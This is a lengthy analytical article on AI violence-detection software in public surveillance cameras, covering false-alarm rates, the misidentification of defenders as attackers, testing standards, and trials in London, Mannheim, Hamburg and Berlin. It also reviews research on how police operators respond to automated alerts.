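A detector can have a good AUC and still raise too many alerts to be usable. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested simple detectors that learn what normal footage looks like and flag frames that look different, such as those showing a bicycle on a footpath. Their average AUC was 0.704 on footage from the same dataset they had learned from. With the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, they typically raised 26,406 false alarms an hour. Rashidi counted each falsely flagged frame as a separate alarm, at ten frames a second, so merging neighbouring frames would greatly reduce that number.

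On footage from other datasets, the average AUC fell to 0.499, and false alarms rose to 32,456 an hour, about as many as flagging 90% of normal frames at random would produce (32,400). These detectors were deliberately simple and were not built to detect fights, but the drop is a good reason not to rely on a false-alarm rate measured somewhere else. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, makes a similar point in its guidance on live facial recognition, saying that forces will usually find it informative to measure accuracy on operationally realistic data.

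### Fewer false alarms do not protect defenders

False positives involve no real fight, while wrong-person errors happen only in real ones.

Suppose each fight at the station has one defender, and the software labels someone as the attacker in every fight it detects, but mislabels 37% of defenders as attackers. The 37%, used here only as an illustration, is the average share of victims labelled as aggressors by the models Baker and colleagues tested on a benchmark. With 1.8 fights detected a day, the software would mislabel about 0.67 defenders a day (1.8 × 0.37), or about 20 a month.

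The version with a tenth of the false alarms would also misjudge about 0.67 defenders a day, because the alerts it no longer sends were about hugs and people running for trains, which involved no defenders. Raising recall to 100% would increase the number to 0.74, because the software would detect fights it used to miss and misjudge some of the defenders in them.

Software could also reduce wrong-person errors by missing more fights, but defenders in those fights would then get no help. Testers should therefore report the share of defenders misjudged as well as the daily number of these errors.

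Human checks work much better against false positives than against wrong-person errors. An operator who sees two friends hugging in the clip can dismiss the alert in seconds. In a wrong-person error, the clip shows a real fight, so an operator who checks only for a fight will confirm the alert and pass the mistake on to the guard.

Many products do not label anyone as the attacker, so the operator or guard decides who it is. Testers need to measure how often the operator or guard gets this wrong.

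### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold finds more fights but also produces more false alerts. The table shows three possible settings for the thirty cameras. The recall and false-alarm rates are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them, assuming two fights a day and 37% of defenders misjudged.

| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90% | 60% |
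| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| False alerts a day | 1,296 | 259 | 26 |
| Precision | 0.15% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Fights missed in a year | 37 | 73 | 292 |
| Defenders taken for attackers each day | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

There is a good case for accepting hundreds of false alerts a day if staff can check them quickly. At the medium setting, an operator who spends 20 seconds on each alert needs 87 minutes a day. Staff then see about 657 of the year's 730 fights, which they could not do by watching thirty screens around the clock. A missed attack can end in someone's death, a far greater harm than a few seconds spent on a false alert. A low threshold can also help defenders, since an alert may bring someone to stop the attack.

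The case for using these alerts no longer holds if every alert sends someone to the scene. Sending two guards for ten minutes each time would take 87 hours of staff time a day, and they would almost always find people who had done nothing wrong. A precision of 0.7% can justify checking a screen, but it is far too low to justify stopping a person.

Computer security has the same problem because very few network users are hackers. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

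Lowering the threshold cannot catch everything. The detectors in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) missed some images at every threshold, so very strict detection targets led to many false alarms. Similarly, if a pillar hid an attack from the camera, lowering the threshold would flag more hugs as violence without detecting the attack.

A vendor may offer to recalibrate the scores so that 0.9 means a 90% chance of a fight. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but Pollanen proves that it does not change the likelihood ratio at the matching threshold. The clips keep the same ranking, so the operator faces the same trade-off between missed fights and false alerts.

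Requiring many warning signs before an alert also helps less than one might expect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited. Each fact has a 0.5% chance of looking suspicious by coincidence, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. In a city of one million innocent people, it would flag about 226, because any 15 matches are enough, even though the chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular facts is practically zero.

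That model covers mass data screening, not cameras, but the Mannheim software also adds up "critical" activities before it sends an alert, and people in a busy square make many harmless movements that it could count. In the model, an innocent person has five chance matches on average, and raising that average to six produces about six times as many false flags. One square could therefore have far more false alerts than another that is only slightly quieter.

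### What a fair test would report

A fair test would use the threshold that staff will use in practice, and would report at least these figures:

- false alerts per camera per day, on ordinary footage that includes nights and weekends
- the share of real fights that the software finds
- the share of defenders it flags as attackers, and the share of attackers it correctly identifies
- how often it answers "cannot tell"
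- all of these for different groups of people

The figure for defenders is:

$$\text{defender error rate} = \frac{\text{defenders flagged as attackers}}{\text{defenders in detected fights}}$$

It needs the figure for attackers beside it, because software that never names an attacker would have a defender error rate of zero.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a false alert. *VESSI* (2026) asked vision-language models about 13 types of crime in 50 normal videos, using three wordings for each, and counted every "yes" as a false alert. It noted, however, that some of the flagged frames might still deserve an operator's attention. A test at a station could count such alerts separately, so that an alert about someone who had collapsed is not grouped with one about a hug.

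Missed fights are hard to count because the software does not report them. In the thirty-camera example, it misses one fight every five days. If testers watched a random 1% of the windows without alerts, they would find a missed fight about once every 500 days. They would do better to compare the alerts with police reports and staff logs, and to stage some fights in front of the cameras.

**Results by group.** A good overall result can hide poor results for one group. The two fire and smoke detectors met their developers' target of detecting 95% of positive images overall, but they found only about 91% to 92% of the images that showed smoke without fire. Similarly, a low average error rate for defenders could hide a high one for men, whom the models in Baker and colleagues' benchmark recognised as victims less often than women.

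False alerts should also be counted separately for each group. Pollanen shows that precision can be lower for a heavily policed group even if its members offend at the same rate as everyone else. More police contact puts more "risk factors" on the records of people who would not reoffend, so the tool flags more of them by mistake. With cameras, differences in movement could have the same effect. If teenagers play-fight more than adults do, alerts about teenagers will be wrong more often unless the software can recognise play.

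The best way to test role assignment would be to stage pairs of scenes with the same actors, clothes and camera that differ only in who started the violence. Both scenes would end with the same ten seconds of footage, in which a man walks towards a woman and she shoves him. One scene would start with him grabbing her and her breaking free. In the other, she would grab him first, and he would break free and then come back for the bag he had dropped.

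Software that always treats the person who shoves as the attacker would get half the clips right, the same as guessing between the two people. Testers should count a pair of clips as correct only if the software gets both right. That software would then score zero, and guessing would score 25%.

A third version would contain only the last ten seconds. The correct answer would be "cannot tell", because the footage is identical whoever started the fight. The actors should also swap roles, so that the software cannot succeed by linking a man, a dark jacket or the left side of the picture with attacking. There is some evidence that swapping roles makes the test demanding. On basic questions, most of the models that Baker and colleagues tested were worse at rejecting wrong answers that reversed the roles than wrong answers taken from other videos.

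Testers could show operators the same clips with and without the software's label to find out whether the label changes whom they would stop. Staged scenes are less useful for estimating false alerts because nobody can script everything people do on a platform in a week.

### How many events a test needs

A test on a few fights provides very little evidence of a system's accuracy. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that they would include the true figure in about 95 out of 100 such tests.

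| Fights or defenders in the test | Range if the software finds 90% of fights | Range if it misjudges 37% of defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 22% to 54% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 28% to 47% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 32% to 42% |

A sample of about 100 defenders is enough for a rough estimate of how often the software misjudges defenders, and about 400 would narrow the estimate to within five percentage points. Comparing groups takes a larger sample. If the software misjudged 37% of defenders in one group and 27% in another, a test would need about 340 defenders from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

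At two fights a day, the station would need 50 days to record 100 fights and 200 days to record 400. Recording enough defenders would take longer, because in some fights both people are attackers. Staging paired scenes would be much faster. Mannheim's police have acted out 2,000 scenes to train their software, and 400 pairs would require only 800 scenes.

False alerts are easier to measure because there are so many of them, but a short test can still mislead. The software in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), which detects tampering with cameras, had no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage. When a test records none, the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, is about three divided by the length of the test:

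$$\frac{3}{9.09\ \text{hours}} \approx 0.33\ \text{per hour} \approx 7.9\ \text{per camera per day}$$

That would still allow up to 237 false alarms a day across thirty cameras. A vendor would need about three full days of footage without a false alarm to show that a camera produces fewer than one a day.

### What existing tests measure

Several public bodies have developed tests or standards for video software, but the ones below deal with detecting events and do not cover who started them.

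Britain's *Imagery library for intelligent detection systems* provided about 24 hours of footage for each of its event-detection scenarios, such as abandoned baggage and parked vehicles. None of the listed scenarios was a fight. The government stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, according to the page for the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011).

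A newer international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), sets out how to test and grade software that analyses video in real time. National standards bodies across Europe must adopt it by 30 April 2027. Its scope statement gives loitering, tailgating and a person lying on the ground as examples of what such software detects. Its ten sets of test sequences cover tasks such as detecting intrusion, crowd density and movement in the wrong direction. Neither list includes detecting fights or distinguishing attackers from defenders.

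Europe's standards bodies are also drafting general rules for evaluating computer vision, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft's scope includes how to choose and interpret quality measures. It does not mention role assignment, but testers might be able to apply the rules to that task. The draft is linked to the EU's AI Act and is planned for publication in March 2027.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a good way of measuring false alerts. Its *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) scores software mainly by the share of events it misses at a fixed rate of 0.1 false alarms per minute of video. That rate is generous, allowing 144 false alarms per camera per day for each activity. The 20 activities include opening a car door and reading a document, but not fighting. More than 100 actors performed the scenes, so a large staged test is practical.

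The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) tests and certifies CCTV software in categories that include fighting, loitering and arson, according to *AI 기반 지능형 CCTV 이상행위 탐지 성능 개선 방안*, a Korean paper on detecting abnormal behaviour. About 140 companies held a certificate in October 2023. The agency stages events and films them with near, medium and distant cameras, in clips of up to ten minutes.

An alert counts as correct if it comes between two seconds before the event and ten seconds after it, according to LG Uplus' press release *LG유플러스, U+지능형CCTV, 침입·배회·방화 분야 KISA 인증 완료* (2020). Software needs a score of 90 to pass, and Asia Business Daily's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing* also gives the pass mark as 90%. The score doesn't show how many false alerts a station should expect in a day, or how often the software would confuse a defender with an attacker.

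## Results from camera systems in use

A year of use on a real platform or square could supply what those tests lack, because the footage would include hugs, real fights and staff who have to react to both. Operators in London, Mannheim, Hamburg and Berlin have connected behaviour detection to public cameras, but they have mostly published alert totals, which don't show how many alerts were right.

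### Willesden Green, London

Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the Underground, tested video analysis software at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. It wanted a small station with many passengers and few staff. The software analysed pictures from 24 existing cameras, which were about 20 years old and had no microphones, and sent alerts to supervisors on a desktop computer or an iPad. It was meant to detect many things, including people on the track, wheelchairs, litter, weapons and aggression.

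The project team found aggression too hard to detect. Its own review, TfL's *Smart Stations*, gives two reasons. One is the training data that a detector would have needed, and the other is redacted in the released copy. The team switched to detecting raised arms, a simpler signal that it describes as common behaviour linked to acts of aggression.

PoliticsHome's *Test tube* reports that raised arms triggered the alert because people often raise them in violent situations, for example to surrender. But someone who is surrendering is not the attacker. The woman on the platform would have set off the alert when she put her arms up, before she pushed anyone, while the man following her with his arms at his sides would not have. TfL would have filed her alert under "Crime & Anti-Social Behaviour".

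TfL found a good use for the raised-arms alert. A member of staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise their arms, and the supervisor would get an alert and send help. This works as long as supervisors know that the person with raised arms may be the one in danger. A supervisor who knew only the alert's category name could easily assume that person was the threat.

The raised-arms trigger produced 66 alerts, including those that staff set off on purpose while testing it. At most 66 alerts were false, or one every five or six days if the trigger ran all year, so a supervisor could review each one. PoliticsHome reports that some alerts came from people who had simply put their arms in the air.

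The detector's recall is unknown because TfL had no reports of workplace violence at the station during the trial and its review does not count fights between passengers. An attacker who grabs someone's coat or punches from waist height may never raise his arms, so a detector that looks for raised arms could miss a lot of violence while producing very few false alerts.

The other alerts in the same category show why totals can mislead. Of 720 in all, 644 were about unfolded bicycles and e-scooters. The software could not distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters, and TfL eventually switched both detectors off. Six more alerts were about weapons, although nobody reported a weapon at the station. All six probably came from TfL's own tests, which its figures include. In those tests, a police firearms officer held a machete and a handgun in various parts of the closed station.

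The software raised more than 44,000 alerts across all categories and closed about 25,000 of them automatically. Most of those were presumably fare evasion alerts, which TfL had agreed with the unions not to send to station staff because of concerns about violence. Supervisors received the other 19,000, about 55 a day, which included both correct and mistaken alerts.

Supervisors could mark each alert as "valid (action required)", "valid (no action required)" or "invalid". The number marked invalid would be a good estimate of the false alerts, but TfL's review does not give it. Staff acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts, sometimes hours or days late. TfL then set the system to close any alert left unanswered for an hour, so an alert about someone raising their arms to call for help could have been closed without anybody seeing it. Using the dashboard was voluntary, and staff acknowledged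 fewer alerts towards the end of the trial.

Supervisors had three options for marking an alert, but none for reporting that the software had flagged the wrong person. The options worked well for some errors. For example, the software correctly detected two people going through a ticket gate together, but many of the pairs were parents with children. The team marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate.

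The same process could not have corrected a mistake about who the attacker was, because a supervisor would rightly mark a real fight as valid whichever person they took for the attacker. The dashboard had no option for recording who was attacking whom, though a note in the station logbook might have included it.

Supervisors also had little information. The system blurred everyone's face, so supervisors could not see fear or anger. For some alerts, including those about fare evasion, they got three still images taken one second apart. These cover two seconds, about as much as the short-clip classifiers use.

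In the second half of the trial, TfL removed the blurring from the faces of people it believed were evading fares, so that it could link repeat offences. It was therefore keeping identifiable faces within a year, although the system had been designed to keep people anonymous. TfL never built a case against anyone this way because staff submitted too few reports. If an operator did the same for violence alerts, someone the software had flagged once for defending themselves could be recorded as a repeat offender.

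The system sometimes gave no alert when something had happened. Once, a graphics processor failed, and the team noticed only after a few days, when its staged events produced no alerts. Strong sunlight also caused missed detections. For most triggers the team had to mark out an area of the picture, and the software was unlikely to detect anything outside it.

### Mannheim

The Mannheim police have been testing behaviour detection software since December 2018. It was analysing footage from 46 of their 70 cameras in October 2025 and 59 of 72 in August 2026. They plan to have 76 cameras. The cameras cover five parts of the city centre, including the station forecourt and the market square, where drug offences and street crime are common.

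The software's best-known mistakes are hugs that it reported as strangling. According to Schwarzbeck, hugging is on the list of movements that the software is supposed to recognise, along with dancing, staggering, sitting and carrying things. The police say that it has to learn these normal situations to distinguish them from the ones that matter to the police. They may have added hugging because of the earlier mistakes. But a hug and a chokehold both put one person's arm around another's neck, and stick figures made from rooftop footage show little else to distinguish them.

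AlgorithmWatch reports that Markus Müller of Fraunhofer imagines police watching live footage in which passers-by appear as stick figures. An officer would need the original footage to tell a hug from an attack.

After almost eight years, the public still doesn't know how often the software is right. According to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, the police have admitted to false alarms every day and said they wanted to lower a daily error rate that was "still in the low double-digit range". Kurz takes this to mean 10% or 20%, but it could also mean ten or twenty false alarms a day.

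If 15% of alarms are wrong, the precision is 85%, which would be excellent for a camera on a busy square. If there are 15 false alarms a day, the precision depends on how many real incidents there are. In a December 2023 reply to the state parliament, Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry reported that officers watching the screens had spotted 552 incidents of interest to the police in the first ten months of that year, or about 1.8 a day. Software that found all of them and also raised 15 false alarms a day would have a precision of about 11%.

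This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may come from different years and the officers must have missed some incidents. The result is also less serious than it sounds, because checking seventeen alarms a day would take an officer only a few minutes.

The ministry's figures also show that the cameras rarely recorded anything serious, even in places the police chose for their high crime. Officers sent a patrol immediately in 334 of the 552 cases. They suspected a crime in 185 of those, or about four a week. Another 22 involved minor offences, and the remaining 127 were mostly other problems, such as medical emergencies and drunkenness. People watching screens found all of these cases without help from the software.

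The ministry was much vaguer about the software. It called the results of the overall system "very reliable and robust", but said in the same reply that the software was not ready for the market, that the police used its alarms only to develop it further, and that nobody logged those alarms in a standard way. Without standard logs, the ministry could not compare the alarms with what had happened, so it is hard to see how anyone could have established that the system was reliable.

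The police have since started to act on the alarms. By October 2025, the officer on duty was deciding after each alarm whether to send someone. By August 2026, the software was running around the clock, and when no video officer was on shift, alarms went to the officer in charge of operations. Alarms are probably most valuable at those times, because nobody is watching the screens. But the officer who receives one has not been watching the square either, and sees the fight only from the moment the software flagged it.

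Kurz's *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (2026) reports that the Mannheim police cannot name a single case in which the software solved or prevented a crime. That is a poor record for such a long trial, though the standard is demanding. The software is mainly meant to make an officer look sooner, and if a patrol breaks up a fight a minute earlier as a result, nobody can prove what would have happened in that minute. It is harder to excuse the lack of a log of alarms and response times, which would still let the police show whether they had arrived sooner.

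The project was due to end after five years, but the ministry extended it to November 2026 and promised a final evaluation in early 2027, with researchers taking part. On 24 November 2026 Kurz reported that the project was continuing. The police also plan to add cameras and film thousands more training scenes, so they evidently do not expect to stop soon.

### Hamburg's public squares

Hamburg's police borrowed the Mannheim software to see whether it would work in another city. In 2023 they ran it for three months on four cameras at Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. They did not retrain it for the new location.

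According to the trade outlet Euro Security, the software looked for behaviours including hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers. Alerts went to the guard room of the local police station, where officers decided whether there was any danger. Looking for onlookers is a clever way to find a fight that the camera can't see properly, because a crowd is easier to detect than two people grappling. But a crowd takes time to gather, so an officer who gets such an alert will probably see the end of the fight, when the person winning may well be the one who was attacked.

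The police counted eleven relevant incidents during the test, or about one every eight days. This is some evidence that the software can find real incidents in a city where it wasn't trained. Calculating its precision would also require the total number of alerts. With 22 alerts, its precision would be 50%, and with 1,100 it would be 1%. Its recall is also unknown.

An outsider would struggle to check any of this. Hamburg did not store the data the software generated, which is good for the privacy of everyone who crossed the square but means that nobody can review the alerts later unless officers wrote them down at the time. Kurz complains that the Hamburg police evaluate themselves, and cites a December 2024 analysis that called the Hansaplatz test a failure.

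The police saw the test as a reason to continue. Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance* reports that they announced a two-year follow-up project with Fraunhofer, starting at the same square and possibly expanding to the area around the main station. This time the plans included training on real footage, and the city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) devoted a chapter of its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025) to the subject. The software has been running again since 1 September 2025.

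OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025) reports that the Hamburg system, by then at Hansaplatz and nearby Hachmannplatz, identified a "dangerous assault" in time for the police to step in. The phrase is probably a translation of the name of a German offence that includes attacks with a weapon and attacks by several people together. The OECD's entry is a short AI-generated summary and gives no details of the fight.

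If the account is right, the software got help to someone under attack sooner. That is the best argument for these systems, and it applies most to people defending themselves. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show how many other alerts the officers had to check that month or whether any of them led to the wrong person.

### Hamburg's underground

In a separate trial on Hamburg's underground railway, the city-owned operator, Hochbahn, has tested software at three stations, Barmbek, Baumwall and Berliner Tor. It started with the existing cameras and then installed new ones at Barmbek and Baumwall, three of them side by side with a unit to analyse the pictures. Hochbahn says the new cameras had considerable advantages. TfL likewise concluded that modern digital cameras would have made its detections more accurate.

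The software looks for five things:

- a person on the tracks
- a person lying down
- too many people on the platform
- nobody on the platform
- a physical fight

In April 2026, Hamburg's government told the city parliament that the software had a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% for both crowded and empty platforms. The government did not say how many cases these rates were based on. If the software had handled 20 cases without a false alarm, its true false-positive rate could still have been as high as about 14%.

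In October 2026 Jan Krampe, a Hochbahn manager, told the parliament's transport committee that some of these figures, including the 0%, were not percentages. He said they related to times, such as how long the software recognised that a platform was empty. Kurz, who read the transcript, found this explanation as unclear as the original figure.

Even a perfect score on those two tasks would be weak evidence that the software can detect fights. The software only has to find people to decide whether a platform is empty, but to recognise a fight it also has to identify what they are doing to each other. An operator who advertised a single accuracy figure for all five tasks could make fight detection look far better than it is.

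The five tasks can also overlap in a way that affects a defender. If the software misses the man's attack and the woman's shove, but the man falls and stays down, it would correctly report a person lying on the platform. That label suggests an accident or illness, so the control room might have no reason to check the earlier footage for an attack.

In a July press release, *Erhöhte Sicherheit am Bahnsteig* (2026), Hamburger Hochbahn calls the tests promising but says that the AI needs more training to be a reliable help. The company leaves open whether it will ever use the technology permanently.

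The company plans to expand the trial anyway, with cameras at Landungsbrücken, which Kurz now expects in early 2027, and at the southern part of the main station later that year. In October, members of the transport committee asked for a report on the first phase. Martin Bill, a senior official in the city's transport ministry, told them there was no final report.

### Berlin and Paris

The newest of these systems is in Berlin, where police began automated monitoring of Kottbusser Tor with 30 cameras in late October 2026. A December 2025 change to the state's police law made this possible, according to a report to the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. A second project is meant to protect buildings at risk. Kurz's *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen* (2026) reports that the project's specification covers fixed and mobile cameras and could extend to drone footage.

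The system at Kottbusser Tor has been running for only about six weeks, so it is too early to judge it, but people sleeping rough are a likely source of unwanted alerts. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, describes a man who sleeps on a mattress on the square, and writes that the software has to register him whenever he lies down. Similarly, TfL's "person on floor" trigger at Willesden Green sent alerts about rough sleepers and beggars at both entrances. Such alerts could get help to someone who has collapsed, but they could also send the police to the same homeless man every night.

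Schwarzbeck (2026) explains in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* that the Berlin software works with stick figures. This reduces the concern that its AI-generated training videos might teach it to link skin colour with an alarm.

Berlin could still produce better evidence than the other cities. Thirty cameras running for six weeks add up to about 1,260 camera-days, enough to measure precisely the number of false alerts per camera per day. The police would only have to record every alert and what the officer found.

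France's trial of video analysis around the 2024 Paris Olympics is of little use for this question because fighting was not among the eight kinds of event the software was allowed to look for. Those included abandoned objects, crowding and people on the ground after a fall. Fighting may have been left out because the software could not detect it reliably. In its 2023 reply, Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry said that, as far as it knew, commercial products were good at detecting objects and people but could not yet reliably recognise human movements, which is why it considered the Mannheim project worthwhile.

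### The operators' case

Operators argue that people cannot watch this many screens properly, but they do not claim that their software can replace a human observer. Hochbahn's guards have to cover 93 underground stations, on patrol or from a control room. Software does not get tired, while the officers at the screens in Mannheim change over every two hours.

The Mannheim police report that camera surveillance helps even without behaviour detection. They say that live pictures let them send a patrol immediately, and that patrols reach incidents in the monitored areas within a few minutes on average, much faster than elsewhere. If software found incidents that officers overlook, the people involved might get help just as fast, but the alert logs needed to check this are missing.

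TfL's software detected passengers who fell at Willesden Green and needed assistance, and staff made many more announcements telling people to step back from the platform edge. These benefits came from detecting where people were and whether they had fallen, but TfL gave up on detecting aggression itself.

Mannheim's city administration calls the project a success story and argues that police would watch far fewer people if officers looked at the pictures only when the software raised an alarm. That would be a real improvement in privacy over constant observation, but so far officers still watch the screens all the time, and the software runs alongside them.

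People in Mannheim seem to like the video surveillance there. In surveys by Heidelberg University's criminology institute, the share who said it made them feel safer rose from 51% in 2020 to 58% in 2022/2023. More than 5,000 people answered each survey. In 2020, 4% felt less safe and 6% avoided the monitored places.

According to the ministry's summary, the people who avoided these places or changed their behaviour there tended to have little respect for rules and were more willing to commit offences, so the result could count as a success. That description may fit most of them, but someone who had once defended themselves and then been stopped by the police would also have a good reason to stay away, and a survey about feelings of safety would not show this.

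### The systems compared

None of the published figures show how often staff mistook a defender for the attacker. An operator could measure this without new technology. The officer who dealt with a fight would record who had attacked whom, and the operator would compare that with whom the control-room officer had first suspected. Mannheim's officers already confirm real alarms to help train the software, so they would only need to fill in one more field.

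| System | Period | Cameras analysed | Signs of violence | Published results | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willesden Green, London | October 2022 to September 2023 | 24 | Raised arms, weapons | 66 raised-arms alerts, including tests; over 44,000 alerts of all kinds | TfL's project team |
| Mannheim police | Since December 2018 | 59 of 72 in August 2026 | Punches, kicks, shoves, chokeholds, body postures | False alarms every day; no total for 2025 | Police and ministry so far; evaluation with researchers due in early 2027 |
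| Hamburg police | Three months in 2023; again since September 2025 | 4 in 2023 | Hitting, kicking, pushing, onlookers | 11 relevant incidents in 2023; an assault detected in 2025 | The police themselves |
| Hamburg underground | First phase ended in early 2026; trial continuing | Sets of three new cameras at two stations | Physical fights | 100% detection of crowded and empty platforms, without case numbers | Hochbahn; no final report |
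| Kottbusser Tor, Berlin | Since late October 2026 | 30 | Movements of stick figures | Too early | Too early |

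## From an alert to a stop or an arrest

The operator is looking at a woman on the platform who has just shoved a man and picked up a bottle. The operator and the officers who meet her a few minutes later will decide what happens to her. Police forces present this as the main safeguard, because people make the decisions, not the software. Britain's police chiefs have adopted a covenant under which AI must support human judgement and not replace it. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) calls the covenant a step in the right direction, but warns that it can backfire if officers treat the software's advice as objective truth.

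### From the screen to the patrol

In Mannheim, the officer at the screens sees the flagged scene in a yellow frame beside the live picture. In Berlin, a monitor in the control room switches on and shows the scene. According to Schwarzbeck, the officer on duty there can dismiss the scene as harmless or send a patrol to check people's papers or even search them. Berlin has no list of target behaviours like Mannheim's, so it is unclear whether a shove, raised arms or something else would set off the alarm.

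Control rooms make careful judgement difficult. *See no evil*, a review of research on camera surveillance, lists information overload, distraction and long shifts among the operators' problems. The operator then has to summarise several seconds of video in a sentence or two for the patrol. "Woman attacking a man with a bottle" is easy to act on, but it contains two guesses, because she has not used the bottle and nobody has established that she is the attacker.

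The officers arrive after the shove is over. They see where people are standing, who is injured, and a bottle, and they hear two accounts of what happened. Injuries are a poor guide to who started it, because someone who defends herself well may be unhurt while her attacker is bleeding. If the radio message described her as the attacker, the officers will probably go to her first. They have good reason to take the bottle from her whatever her role was, but doing so gives her attacker a chance to tell his version first.

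She might also have left by then, as many people would. Schwarzbeck writes that Berlin's police keep the full video for at least 28 days and can run a screenshot through the federal police's face recognition system. The system can return the name, date of birth and address of someone the police have photographed before or who has applied for asylum in Germany. The police could therefore visit a woman who ran away from her attacker and treat her as a suspect, while the attacker stays unknown if he has no record.

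### Whether people correct the software

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it mainly in aviation and health care. The closest police parallel to a violence alert is live face recognition. A camera matches passers-by against a list of wanted people, and officers have a few seconds to decide whether to stop someone.

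*'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, examines the two major British police trials of facial recognition. In London, officers considered 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to intercept the person. *UK Report on Facial Recognition AGAIN notes need for trained human operators* quotes the study as calling officers' deference to the software "largely habitual", while stressing that some were sceptical. Officers turned down 16 of the 42 alerts, so the human check had some effect.

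*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) also examined the London trials. It describes a "presumption to intervene", which Computer Weekly explains as officers tending to approach people the system had matched, even when the match was wrong. Officers in those trials could check a match by comparing two faces and asking for identification, but an officer checking who started a fight has no reference photograph to use.

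Experiments with police suggest that officers do not follow advice blindly. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers chose between two places to cut off the fleeing offenders, and a mock AI system recommended one. Interviews with other officers had established which place experienced police would normally pick.

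The officers' trust averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the advice matched police intuition and about 4.9 when it did not. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already thinks. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, tested the related idea that officials follow an algorithm selectively. Selten and colleagues cite that study's results as evidence that people trust such advice more when it fits existing stereotypes.

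Confirmation bias is a bigger danger to people who defend themselves than blind obedience to the software. An operator can easily dismiss an alert triggered by a hug. But if the software reports an assault when a woman shoves a man in self-defense, the clip appears to confirm the label, and nothing prompts the operator to doubt either.

People's stated views of algorithms are also a poor guide to how they use them. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work. Each imagined being a judge deciding whether to let police search a suspect's home. An anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a face recognition program had identified the suspect, always with 75% confidence. The program was as persuasive as the eyewitness, and support for the search was about 5% higher with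 either than with the informant. Some respondents who wrote that they distrusted the technology still said they would probably approve the search.

There is less research on camera operators. *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* describes a simulation in which a mock system helped people detect and track events and displayed its confidence level. When this information was reliable, it reduced their workload and left them with more spare attention. That helps because an operator with spare attention can also look at what the man is doing. But an operator could easily read a figure such as "94%" beside a clip as the chance that the woman is guilty of something, when it would refer to the chance of a fight.

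In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 experiment at Towson University, 149 members of the public compared a photograph of a robber with three similar faces. The researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face scored 98 at 4.21 on average and the face scored 84 at 3.20. In a second task, they most often picked the man whom the researchers had randomly described as having committed similar crimes before. The word "suspect" on an alert might affect an operator in the same way, although the participants were not police and were judging faces rather than behavior.

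A person and the software together don't necessarily make better decisions than the software alone. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. AI advice generally helped them, but they often accepted wrong advice, and as a group they did no better than the AI alone. Some individuals beat it, so choosing and training the right operators might help. Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which correct AI advice improved people's accuracy even after researchers had told them to ignore it.

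A common proposal is to add explanations to the software's alerts. In the Dutch experiment, short explanations had no significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations using text, pictures or both together on retired police officers and laypeople. The combination increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. An explanation of a violence alert would probably mention an outstretched arm and a tilted torso. It would be accurate, but the operator could not learn from it who had attacked whom.

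### How replay speed affects judgements of intent

An operator who is unsure may replay the clip, perhaps in slow motion. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants, using real surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the action was more intentional than people who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had more time to act.

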